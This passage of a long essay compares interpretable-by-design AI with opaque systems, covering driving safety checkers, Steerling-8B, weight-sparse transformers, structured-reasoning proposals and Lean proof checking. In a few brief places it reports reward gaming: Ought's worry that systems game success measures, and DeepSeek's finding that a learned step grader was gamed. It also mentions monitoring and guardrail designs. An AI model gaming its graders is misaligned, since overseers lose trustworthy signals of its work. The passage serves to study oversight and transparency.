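Measurement errors are a smaller problem than objects missing from the list, because engineers can add a margin for errors of known size but not for a missing object. Suppose the checker measures the speed of the car ahead as 15 metres per second when it is really 10. The correct minimum gap is about 62 metres, so a car 55 metres behind passes a check it should fail.

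The checker therefore needs very reliable perception, which is the part of driving that is hardest to write down as rules. If the checker uses another learned network to find pedestrians, the developer has to certify that network instead. This is still easier than certifying the whole driver, because the checker can treat anything solid in the path as an obstacle without classifying it as a pedestrian or a parked scooter, and lidar measures solid surfaces fairly directly. The red-light checker of Janssen and colleagues avoided the perception problem by taking other vehicles' speeds from the simulator.

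Making the checker more sensitive also creates a risk. It can trigger sudden braking for steam or a drifting plastic bag, which can cause a rear-end collision on a fast road.

### Can two channels multiply reliability?

One answer to missed objects is to use two separate perception channels, for example one with cameras and another with lidar and radar. Suppose, with invented figures, that each misses a dangerous object with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour. If the misses are independent, the probability that both channels miss in the same hour is

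$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$$

or once in 100 million hours. This also seems to make testing affordable. By the rule for clean records used earlier for crashes, confirming each channel's rate takes about 30,000 hours without a miss. Confirming the combined rate directly would take about 300 million.

The saving depends entirely on independence. Suppose a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as heavy rain or a van hiding the pedestrian. If each channel misses with probability $p$ per hour, then

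$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)p\big]^2$$

With $p = 10^{-4}$ and a shared cause in only 1 per cent of misses, both channels miss together at a rate of about $10^{-6}$, or once in a million hours. That is 100 times better than one channel, but 100 times worse than the $10^{-8}$ expected if the channels missed independently. The affordable test would probably not reveal the problem, because only 0.03 joint misses are expected in 30,000 hours.

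Shared failures seem to be common even when people write software separately. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 versions of one program, written independently to the same specification. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than if their failures had been independent. The programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Two networks trained on similar recordings, with labels from the same team, could easily fail on the same cases too.

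Two channels that use different sensors are more likely to fail independently than two networks that use the same cameras, because darkness impairs a camera but hardly affects lidar. The developer still has to measure how often the channels fail together. ISO 26262 also requires independence, since it lets a developer assign the strict requirement to the checker only if the checker is sufficiently independent of the network.

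Readable outputs make $\beta$ much easier to measure. If both channels produce object lists, engineers can compare them on every recorded drive and count the objects that both missed, including parked cars and distant pedestrians that posed no danger. Harmless misses are far more common than dangerous ones, so a reasonable estimate of $\beta$ requires much less driving, although the share may differ in dangerous scenes. A pure network produces no object list, so its developer would have to wait for cases in which the network proposed a dangerous path and the checker approved it.

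## How much capability does a transparent architecture cost?

Researchers who work with tabular data or language models can compare readable and opaque models directly, whereas crash records can't isolate the effect of readable structure. The measured penalty ranges from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in compute, depending on the data and on how much of the computation people want to read.

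### Tables of meaningful features

A transparent architecture gives up the least capability when the input is a table whose columns already mean something to people, such as age or blood pressure. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth for such data. One of her examples was COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On records from Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

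Rudin's theoretical reason for expecting accurate simple models is that many different models often reach nearly the same accuracy on a dataset. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one, though this isn't guaranteed and finding it can take a lot of computation. Her practical reason is that people who can read a model notice mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improves accuracy.

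A standard readable model for tables is the generalized additive model, which gives each feature $x_i$ its own curve $f_i$ and adds up the results:

$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

Suppose such a model estimates the probability that the pedestrian at the kerb will step out. The numbers here are invented. The model starts from $-2.6$ and adds 0.4 because the pedestrian is half a metre from the road. It then adds 1.7 if they are looking at a phone, or subtracts 1.7 if they are watching the traffic. The totals are $-0.5$ and $-3.9$. Converting each total $F$ to a probability with the usual formula, $1/(1+e^{-F})$, gives 38 and 2 per cent, the risks in the earlier example. Anyone can check or change the 1.7, and the effect of changing it is predictable.

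The weakness is that each feature has the same effect whatever the others are, so someone looking at a phone five metres from the road also gets the extra 1.7. Designers can add a term $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for a pair of features, which is still easy to plot. Gao and colleagues note in their survey that pairs make fitting require much more computation, a problem that a later method, the explainable boosting machine, reduced.

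Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that TabPFN, an opaque network pre-trained on synthetic tables, beat earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Rudin's argument remains strong against the black boxes of 2019, but additive models now have to be compared with networks like TabPFN.

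Her claim was about data with meaningful features, and it doesn't carry over directly to images or text. For example, a curve for the brightness of one pixel doesn't show whether the picture contains a pedestrian.

### From features to concepts

The concept bottleneck models described earlier are designed to recover the advantages of a table. One stage computes the meaningful columns, and a second works out the answer from them. Koh and colleagues introduced the strict version, which has no bypass channel, in 2020, and Gao and colleagues report that it often loses accuracy. Designers can add a bypass channel, and can also represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one to capture shades of meaning.

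The labels can also become misleading if the two stages are trained together, because a concept's value may then carry information that its label doesn't describe. A variable labelled "sports", for instance, might also encode gender. Editing it would still change the output as predicted, but the label would only partly explain why. Training the stages separately prevents this kind of leakage, but then the second stage isn't trained on the first stage's mistakes, a problem that joint training solved for driving forecasters.

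### How Steerling-8B works

The largest test of the idea in a language model is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens (word fragments). Steerling is a diffusion model, so it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over many steps, whereas most language models write one token after another.

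A concept bottleneck needs labels, and no suitable labels existed for a corpus of trillions of words. Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had another language model tag each one with words or phrases. This produced 14 million distinct tags. The team grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, named the rest automatically and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus.

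Automatic names can sound convincing without describing anything real, so the team ran tests with human raters. Nine annotators, shown only the words most characteristic of each concept, judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses and were incoherent in 17 per cent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, raters gave the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. That supports the naming method, but the sample is too small to establish that each of the 33,732 labels is accurate.

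The concept layer sits at the very end of the model. At each position, the main network produces a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$, which an ordinary model would convert directly into a score for every possible token. Steerling first splits $h$ into parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{named concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unnamed concepts}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{remainder}}$$

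Here $k_i$ is how strongly named concept $i$ is present, from 0 to 1, and $K_i$ is a learned list of numbers that represents it. The 101,196 unnamed concepts work in the same way, but the model learns them without labels. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left. Since the final step is linear, the score of token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

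where $W_y$ is the list of numbers that the model uses to score that token. To take an invented case, the word "pedestrian" might score 7, with 3 points from "road safety", 1 from "urban transport", 2 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder. The split is exact. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any score, so the list is short enough to inspect.

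These contributions explain only the last step. Nearly all the concepts are topics, and just eight of the labels concern alignment. Someone could learn that "road safety" raised a word's score, but not how the main network concluded that the passage was about road safety or solved a problem stated in it. Steerling is like a driving system that lists the objects it detects without showing how it detected them. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

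### Steering by concept

The same representation lets people steer the model. To make it write about a topic, an operator scales the concept's list $K_c$ to a standard length and adds it to the model's internal numbers in the later layers. The strength varies by concept so that the largest effect on any token's score is the same for every concept. To suppress a topic, the operator subtracts the list and also lowers the final scores of the tokens that the concept favours.

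Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Another language model graded each text from 0 to 2 on how clearly the concept appeared and on writing quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, first version of the model | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

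Steering expresses a concept more strongly than a prompt does, but it considerably reduces output quality. In the first version, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the operator pushed them. The model's training had not included steering, so Guide Labs added short periods of it, which barely affected benchmark scores.

By the editing test, then, Steerling's concepts are genuinely in use.

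### How much of the prediction is still unreadable?

Because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to the original $h$. The layer therefore rewrites the same numbers without restricting what information passes through, as an object list would. Training moves as much as possible into the two concept parts, partly by dropping some of the remainder at random. This helps explain why the loss of capability can be small.

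Madsen and colleagues measure success by the share of each score's total magnitude that comes from concepts. That share was 87.6 per cent in the base model and 89.3 per cent after instruction tuning. However, the measure includes concepts that have no names, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction someone could understand from the labels.

Adding up magnitudes can understate the remainder's importance. Suppose named concepts add 5 points to a score, unnamed ones subtract 4, and the remainder adds 1. The concepts then account for 9 of the 10 points of magnitude, or 90 per cent, but their net effect is 1 point, the same as the remainder's.

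The remainder may not disappear in larger models. Madsen and colleagues extrapolated the concepts' share from small models using two curves. One approaches 100 per cent as compute grows, and the other levels off at about 86 per cent. Steerling's share is 87.6 per cent, which lies between the 91.5 and 84.4 per cent that the curves predict for a model of its size.

The best evidence on how much a strict bottleneck reduces capability comes from a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, that the team trained with and without the remainder. Without it, the model predicted text markedly worse from the start. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations, levelled off at about 31 per cent instead of 36. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. It still had all its unnamed concepts, so a model limited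 to the named ones would presumably have done worse.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues trained small left-to-right and diffusion models, with and without the concept layer. For each amount of compute, they trained four to six model sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. They then fitted a power law in which loss is proportional to compute $C$ raised to a negative exponent.

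The paper concludes that the concept layer shifts the exponents by "a small, fixed per-backbone offset". That sounds like a constant cost, but a fixed difference between exponents has effects that build up with scale. Let the ordinary model's loss be $aC^{-p}$ and the transparent model's be $bC^{-q}$. If the transparent model needs $M$ times the compute to reach the same loss, then

$$aC^{-p} = b\,(MC)^{-q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad M = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,p/q - 1}$$

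The compute multiplier $M$ is constant only if $p = q$. If the transparent model improved more slowly, with $q = 0.05$ against $p = 0.06$, the multiplier would grow by 58 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute. The measured $q$ is larger than $p$, so the multiplier shrinks as compute increases.

| Type of model | Exponent without concepts ($p$) | Exponent with concepts ($q$) | Change in multiplier per tenfold increase in compute |
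|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.060 | 0.070 | 28% lower |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 | 46% lower |

Taken literally, this trend means that the multiplier shrinks with scale and that a large enough transparent model would eventually beat the ordinary one. Madsen and colleagues give a more mundane explanation for why the transparent models seem to improve unusually fast as they grow. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it adds proportionally more to the smallest ones. In a model whose main network has about 10 million parameters, the concept layer makes up 89 per cent of the total. By the paper's formula for counting operations, it nearly triples the compute per token at that size, but adds about 14 per cent at 800 million parameters and 3 per cent at 8 billion.

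Steerling's loss shows that the steep slope doesn't last. Extending the power law to its compute budget predicted a loss of about 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A curve that levels off came much closer, predicting 2.61. The actual loss was still 4 per cent higher than that, and with exponents this low, removing 4 per cent takes roughly twice the compute. These fits are therefore too imprecise to distinguish a model with no lasting penalty from one that needs twice the compute.

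The runs also cover a limited range. The paper describes them as spanning three orders of magnitude, but the listed budgets run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 50. The budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only between about $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$. Over that range, the results are evidence against a multiplier that grows with scale. With a fixed library, the overhead from the extra parameters clearly becomes negligible, since it is 4 per cent of the total at 8 billion parameters and would be under 1 per cent at frontier size. It is still unclear whether the readability constraint adds a lasting overhead of its own, because Madsen and colleagues report exponents and not the multiplier itself.

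### What the benchmark scores add

Guide Labs also compares Steerling with open models of similar size, which it says used 2 to 16 times more compute. These are average scores on seven tests for the base models and six for the versions tuned to follow instructions:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
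| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six other base models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11 per cent lower, close to the paper's "within approximately 10%". The gap varies widely between models, and Steerling is 23 per cent below OLMo 2. After instruction tuning, Steerling is 26 per cent below the average of the other five models.

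None of these gaps measures how much the concept layer reduces capability, because a plain model with Steerling's compute would probably also score below most of these models. Some of Steerling's weakness also came from a mistake unrelated to transparency. Late in the main training run, the program hid so much of each text that the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. Further training more than made up for the loss.

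Other differences favour Steerling. It scored 44.4 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 13.1 for LLaMA2 and 17.4 for DeepSeek, but only after a second round of training that included extra mathematics. Without GSM8K, Steerling's average is 52.9, behind LLaMA2's 54.0 and DeepSeek's 54.6. Still, the results show that an 8-billion-parameter model can have a concept layer and remain useful, which nobody had shown before with this many concepts.

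### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary model, nearly all weights (the strengths of the connections in the network) are in use, so each internal unit takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the computation itself readable by forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

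The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could still perform the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting just the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model was using it.

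One circuit, with 12 units and 9 connections, determines whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer produces one signal for the presence of an opening quotation mark and another for its type. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching closing mark.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting what happens on untested inputs is much stronger evidence of understanding a circuit than giving it a plausible label.

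Sparse models with this kind of transparency need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that current chips are built for dense arithmetic. The researchers expect to reduce those figures but think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

Reading the circuits also takes work. The team explained three in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, a concept was often still spread over several units that also did other things. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of active weights fixed made models more capable and easier to read, but the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of active weights.

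A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. That could make interpretation easier to automate. The finding doesn't reduce the cost of training, and the models tested were also small.

### Other designs

Gao and colleagues cover many other ways to build readable language models. They rarely report how many times more compute a design needs, and they note that most of these designs have been tested only at small or moderate scale. One design with a published size comparison is the Backpack model, which gives every word a fixed set of meanings and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. Hewitt and colleagues reported in 2023 that a Backpack needed about 1.4 times as many parameters as an ordinary model to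 match its loss (170 million versus 124 million).

| Design | What people can read | Main cost | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | Concepts behind each token's score | 4% more parameters; any lasting loss penalty unmeasured | 8 billion parameters |
| Backpack | Word meanings and their weights | About 1.4 times the parameters; meanings can only add up | 170 million parameters |
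| CoCoMix | Predicted concepts mixed into the model's internal state | Extra training steps; depends on the quality of the concepts | Small or moderate |
| Many small experts (MONET) | Which specialised parts handled the input | Some experts may go unused; training is harder to balance | Small or moderate |
| Codebook features | Which entries from a fixed list are active | Internal states become approximations | Relatively small language models |
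| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | A curve on every connection | More compute and less stable training | Fall behind ordinary networks as size grows |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Step-by-step circuits | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Tens of millions of active weights |

The designs in the table with small performance penalties leave most of the computation opaque. Steerling makes the final step interpretable and Backpack shows how word meanings combine, but in both, an ordinary network determines which concepts or meanings count. The design that makes the intermediate steps interpretable has by far the largest penalty. A single figure for the penalty would combine very different kinds of interpretability.

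### What this implies for frontier models

Nobody has publicly reported training a frontier-scale model that is interpretable by construction. For weight-sparse models, the reason is the amount of computation required. Steerling's main training run took 320 processors about three weeks. A sparse model would need 32,000 to 320,000 processors for the same time to match an ordinary model from such a run, and it would still be far behind the frontier. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. They propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to learn what kinds of circuit to look for in other models. Another option is to train a sparse model to mirror a frontier model on one narrow subject, such as deception.

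A concept layer could plausibly fit into a frontier model if the library stays at its current size, since its known overhead is small. But Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts, and each named concept needs two lists of numbers as long as the model's internal state. At Steerling's width, a million named concepts would take about 8 billion parameters, as many as the rest of the model. Compressing the lists, as Guide Labs already does for the unnamed concepts, would reduce that number, but in its tests compression also shifted more of the prediction into the remainder.

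Frontier developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, whereas Guide Labs stopped at supervised instruction tuning. Even this tuning increased the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, although the concepts' total share of the prediction rose slightly. Rewards based only on results would not penalize inaccurate concepts, so the reward might have to include the readable share of the prediction.

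The most useful missing experiment would be for Guide Labs to train Steerling again on the same data without the concept layer. The difference in loss would show how much the layer reduces performance at 8 billion parameters. This experiment would be much smaller than a frontier run. The original pretraining took about 161,000 processor-hours, which a large AI company could easily afford.

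## Do reasoning systems built from separate readable steps keep up?

Steerling's concept layer and OpenAI's sparse circuits make the inside of a single network easier to understand. Another approach leaves each network opaque and builds capable AI by connecting many of them through steps or checks that people can inspect. Researchers made five well-known proposals of this kind between 2019 and 2025, but their expectations about whether such systems could compete with end-to-end systems differed widely.

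### Five proposals

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that general AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, including the task of building new services. He assumed that neural networks would stay opaque, but that people could still read the role of each component and monitor what passes between components. A component can't use information it never received, so developers can restrict what it does by restricting its inputs. For example, a system that organises food production calls on services for preparing and delivering food. A call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins might trigger a warning, even though nobody could read the system's internals.

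Drexler claimed that AI built as separate services would be no less efficient or general than a single general agent, because the agent would need all the same abilities packed into one opaque system. He still expected people to build such agents unless somebody prevented it.

*The spectrum* (2022), by the research non-profit Ought, describes systems whose readable parts are the steps of their reasoning. Ought wanted developers to "supervise process, not outcomes". A process-based system breaks a task into steps that people understand, and its trainers supervise each step instead of only the final result, as they would with an outcome-based system. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a process-based system might clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest.

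Joint training can make even sensible names for a system's parts misleading, as it can in concept bottleneck models. Ought gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. Its "dynamics" network looks like a model of the game but need not represent it in a form anyone could understand.

Ought conceded that end-to-end training can nearly always do better on any one metric, and that structured systems had already lost to it in vision and language, the pattern Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson*. It still argued for structured systems, partly because nobody can collect outcomes to train on for tasks such as forecasting a policy's effects decades ahead. It also expected capable systems to learn to game whatever measure of success their trainers used.

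The start-up Conjecture went further in *Cognitive Emulation*, which proposed building systems that reason as people do and use as little "Magic" as possible, meaning computation that works without anyone knowing why. Developers would keep track of every place they use Magic, much as programmers must label unsafe code in the language Rust. According to Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), users could read how the system solves a problem and edit the method.

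Conjecture accepted that this was a slower route to general AI. A footnote compares Deep Blue, the chess computer that needed a great deal of custom human work, with AlphaZero, which is in a sense simpler and far stronger. Conjecture deliberately aimed for systems limited to roughly human ability rather than superintelligence. Its founders later explained in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) why the market wouldn't enforce such a limit. In most engineering, people who don't understand what they are building soon get stuck, but AI developers can make systems more capable without understanding them, by adding data.

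The other two proposals put the readable parts outside the system that performs the task. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes three components. A world model predicts how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain uninterpretable. The paper argues that a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable decision-maker, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a method for playing it well.

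They think such systems could remain competitive, partly because developers could reuse the specifications and verification tools for each new model. But they concede that specifications are harder to write for more open-ended settings, and that developers may have to give up either readability or accuracy when modelling human behaviour.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and doesn't pursue goals in it. One part generates theories to account for the data, and another uses them to give probabilistic answers to questions. People could ask why each argument in an explanation is justified, as scientists do in peer review. The system could also act as a guardrail, blocking another AI's proposed action if it estimated that the probability of harm was too high.

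Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many human tasks require agency, which their system lacks by design. They still expect it to speed up science, and to become safer and more accurate with more compute. Their paper is a research plan, so it reports no scores to compare with those of ordinary models.

### Rewarding the steps or the answer

Researchers soon tested Ought's distinction on math problems, where trainers can supervise either the steps or the answer. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two kinds of supervision led to similar numbers of wrong answers on school word problems, but models trained only on answers more often reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

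The following year, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. They used these to train a grader to pick the best of many attempted solutions to each problem. It chose a correct one 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for a grader trained on final answers. At that point, supervising the steps looked both more effective and more transparent than supervising only the final answers.

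That lead didn't last. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it trained by rewarding correct final answers and adherence to a simple format. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek had also tried grading the steps, but reported that this was unsuccessful. Steps were hard to define and to check, and training with a learned grader encouraged the model to game it. Ought had worried about models gaming measures of outcome, but this measure of process could be gamed too, and much more easily than a rule that compares a number with the known answer.

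### Fixed pipelines and free agents in software

Software engineering allows a closer comparison because people have run fixed and free designs with the same model on the same benchmark. SWE-bench gives a system a real code repository and a report of a bug or missing feature. The system changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks that human reviewers screened.

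*Agentless*, which Xia, Deng and colleagues published in July 2024, is a three-stage pipeline. The model first narrows the fault's location from files to functions to lines. It then writes many candidate repairs, and the program runs tests on them and picks one by majority vote. An engineer can see which stage went wrong. The model never decides what to do next, whereas SWE-agent, an earlier system, lets the model choose its own commands for searching, editing and running code.

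| Model | Fixed pipeline | Agent that chooses its own steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 50.8% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.4% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 36.6% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 72.7% |

The first two rows come from the benchmark's leaderboard, and the other four from a July 2025 report on Kimi K2 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In those four, the pipeline wrote a single repair and ran no tests, so it lacked part of what made Agentless effective. The agents also used different tools. Even so, the missing test stage can't easily explain why the agent gained 22 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and lost 5 with Qwen3.

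A fixed order of steps protects a weak model from its own bad decisions. Xia and colleagues argued that one wrong step easily misled the agents of the time, which then built on the mistake. But a pipeline that picks the wrong file will go on to edit it, whereas an agent can run the program, see that the error remains and look elsewhere. Developers have since trained models to do this, often with rewards for passing tests, so the comparison between pipelines and agents also reflects where they put their effort. Nobody has published a frontier comparison that includes a model with comparable training for Agentless's three stages.

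The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, has shrunk as well. For the 49.0 per cent result in the table, Anthropic used little more than a prompt, a command line and a file editor. In 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of code that give the model only a command line. It solved about 65 per cent of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and 74 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Opus 4.5 with its own set-up, so the scaffold still affects the results, though less than the model does.

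Those scores are now a year old, and the benchmark no longer separates the best models well. OpenAI stopped reporting it in early 2026, citing faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. Newer benchmarks use much longer jobs. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites one in which Claude Opus 4.6 independently rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, work that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The steps of such a job would be difficult to lay out in advance.

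An agent's log still lists each command, edit and test, so an engineer can see what it did. But since the move to agents, the cause of a result no longer appears at a predictable place in the log, and the text between the commands may or may not give the model's real reasons.

Drexler has partly revised his view because of such models. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he writes that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but that a single language model can translate, summarise and write code. He accepts that this "significantly (but not decisively)" weakens his claim that general agents would be more complex to build than services. He also points to the growing use of several models and tools together, which fits his original view. His idea of separate roles has held up better than his idea of separate components, since one model can fill many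 roles.

### From AlphaGeometry to ordinary language

In mathematics, structured systems led until 2025. AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2024, combines a hand-built deduction engine with a small language model. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, the engine applies its geometry rules to the diagram until it can deduce nothing new. If that doesn't complete the proof, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of the third side, and the engine runs again. With the midpoint, it can show that the two halves of the triangle match. Every deduction in the finished proof follows a named rule, so a person can read and check it. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier method.

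AlphaGeometry's rules cover only geometry. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced that July, works in Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems in most areas of mathematics. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks whether each step follows from the definitions and what has already been proved. AlphaProof searches for steps and uses reinforcement learning to learn from the proofs Lean accepts.

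At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, earning a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points within the contest's time limits. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, without a geometry engine or Lean. The formal approach matched that result on the same problems, with the company Harmonic also solving five of the six in Lean. But a good result no longer required formal steps, and human graders had to read the English proofs to check them.

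Olympiad proofs are a few pages long and have known solutions. Research proofs can be much longer, and in 2026 models began producing them faster than specialists could read them, so Lean came back into use in a different role, as a way to check them. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reports in his November 2026 post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both come with versions for Lean.

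The question concerns two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Both formulas get enormously long for larger tables. The determinant has a shortcut that needs few operations, and the new result proves that the permanent has none:

$$\text{there is no polynomial } p \text{ such that } \operatorname{size}(\operatorname{perm}_n) \le p(n) \text{ for every } n$$

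Here $\operatorname{perm}_n$ is the permanent of an $n$-by-$n$ matrix, and size is the smallest number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it. A mathematician can read the definitions to check that the Lean version matches this statement, and Lean's kernel checks the proof, however long it is.

Checking has also become easier. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, which announced a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff wrote the Lean version in 24 days. The errors they found in the published arguments were mostly minor.

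### Why exact checking gained ground

Agentless and AlphaGeometry fix the steps a model takes, or let it contribute only at certain points. People designed those limits around what the models of 2024 did badly. As models improved, the limits prevented fewer mistakes and ruled out more good moves. Lean restricts only what counts as a finished proof, so a better model can use any method to find one.

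Suppose that a model's attempt at a problem is right with probability $p$, and that a checker accepts every right attempt but also accepts a wrong one with probability $q$. The share of accepted attempts that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

An exact checker is most valuable on problems where the model is least reliable. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a probability $p = 0.01$ of being right. With software tests that let through 5 per cent of wrong programs ($q = 0.05$), only 17 per cent of the accepted programs are right. With a proof kernel, $q$ is practically zero and nearly every accepted attempt is right. The model can then try 500 times, with a 99 per cent chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent, and nobody has to read the failures.

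It also removes the need for a faithful explanation. A Lean proof is correct even if it has nothing to do with how the model found the result, or is too long for anyone to understand. But it gives people much less than interpretability by construction would, because it shows only that the theorem is true, not how the model works or what it might do on another task.

The same change happened in a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funded work towards the kind of system Dalrymple and colleagues describe. Dalrymple directed the programme, and ARIA had planned to pay for specialised AI that could use its formal tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models had advanced so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the same skills anyway. ARIA cancelled the specialised work, and Ammann, now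 the programme's director, says it moved £18 million to the proof and checking tools.

### The need for a formal statement

A kernel can only check a proof of the statement it receives. If someone had accidentally left multiplication out of the definitions for VP ≠ VNP, the theorem would still be true but trivial, because nobody can compute the permanent of a table with two or more rows from its entries by addition alone. Lean would accept a short proof of it. Mathematicians can usually catch such slips because the definitions are short and many people know what they should be.

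Ordinary software is harder to specify. Consider a program that sorts a list. The obvious requirement is that each item in the output be no larger than the next:

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_m$$

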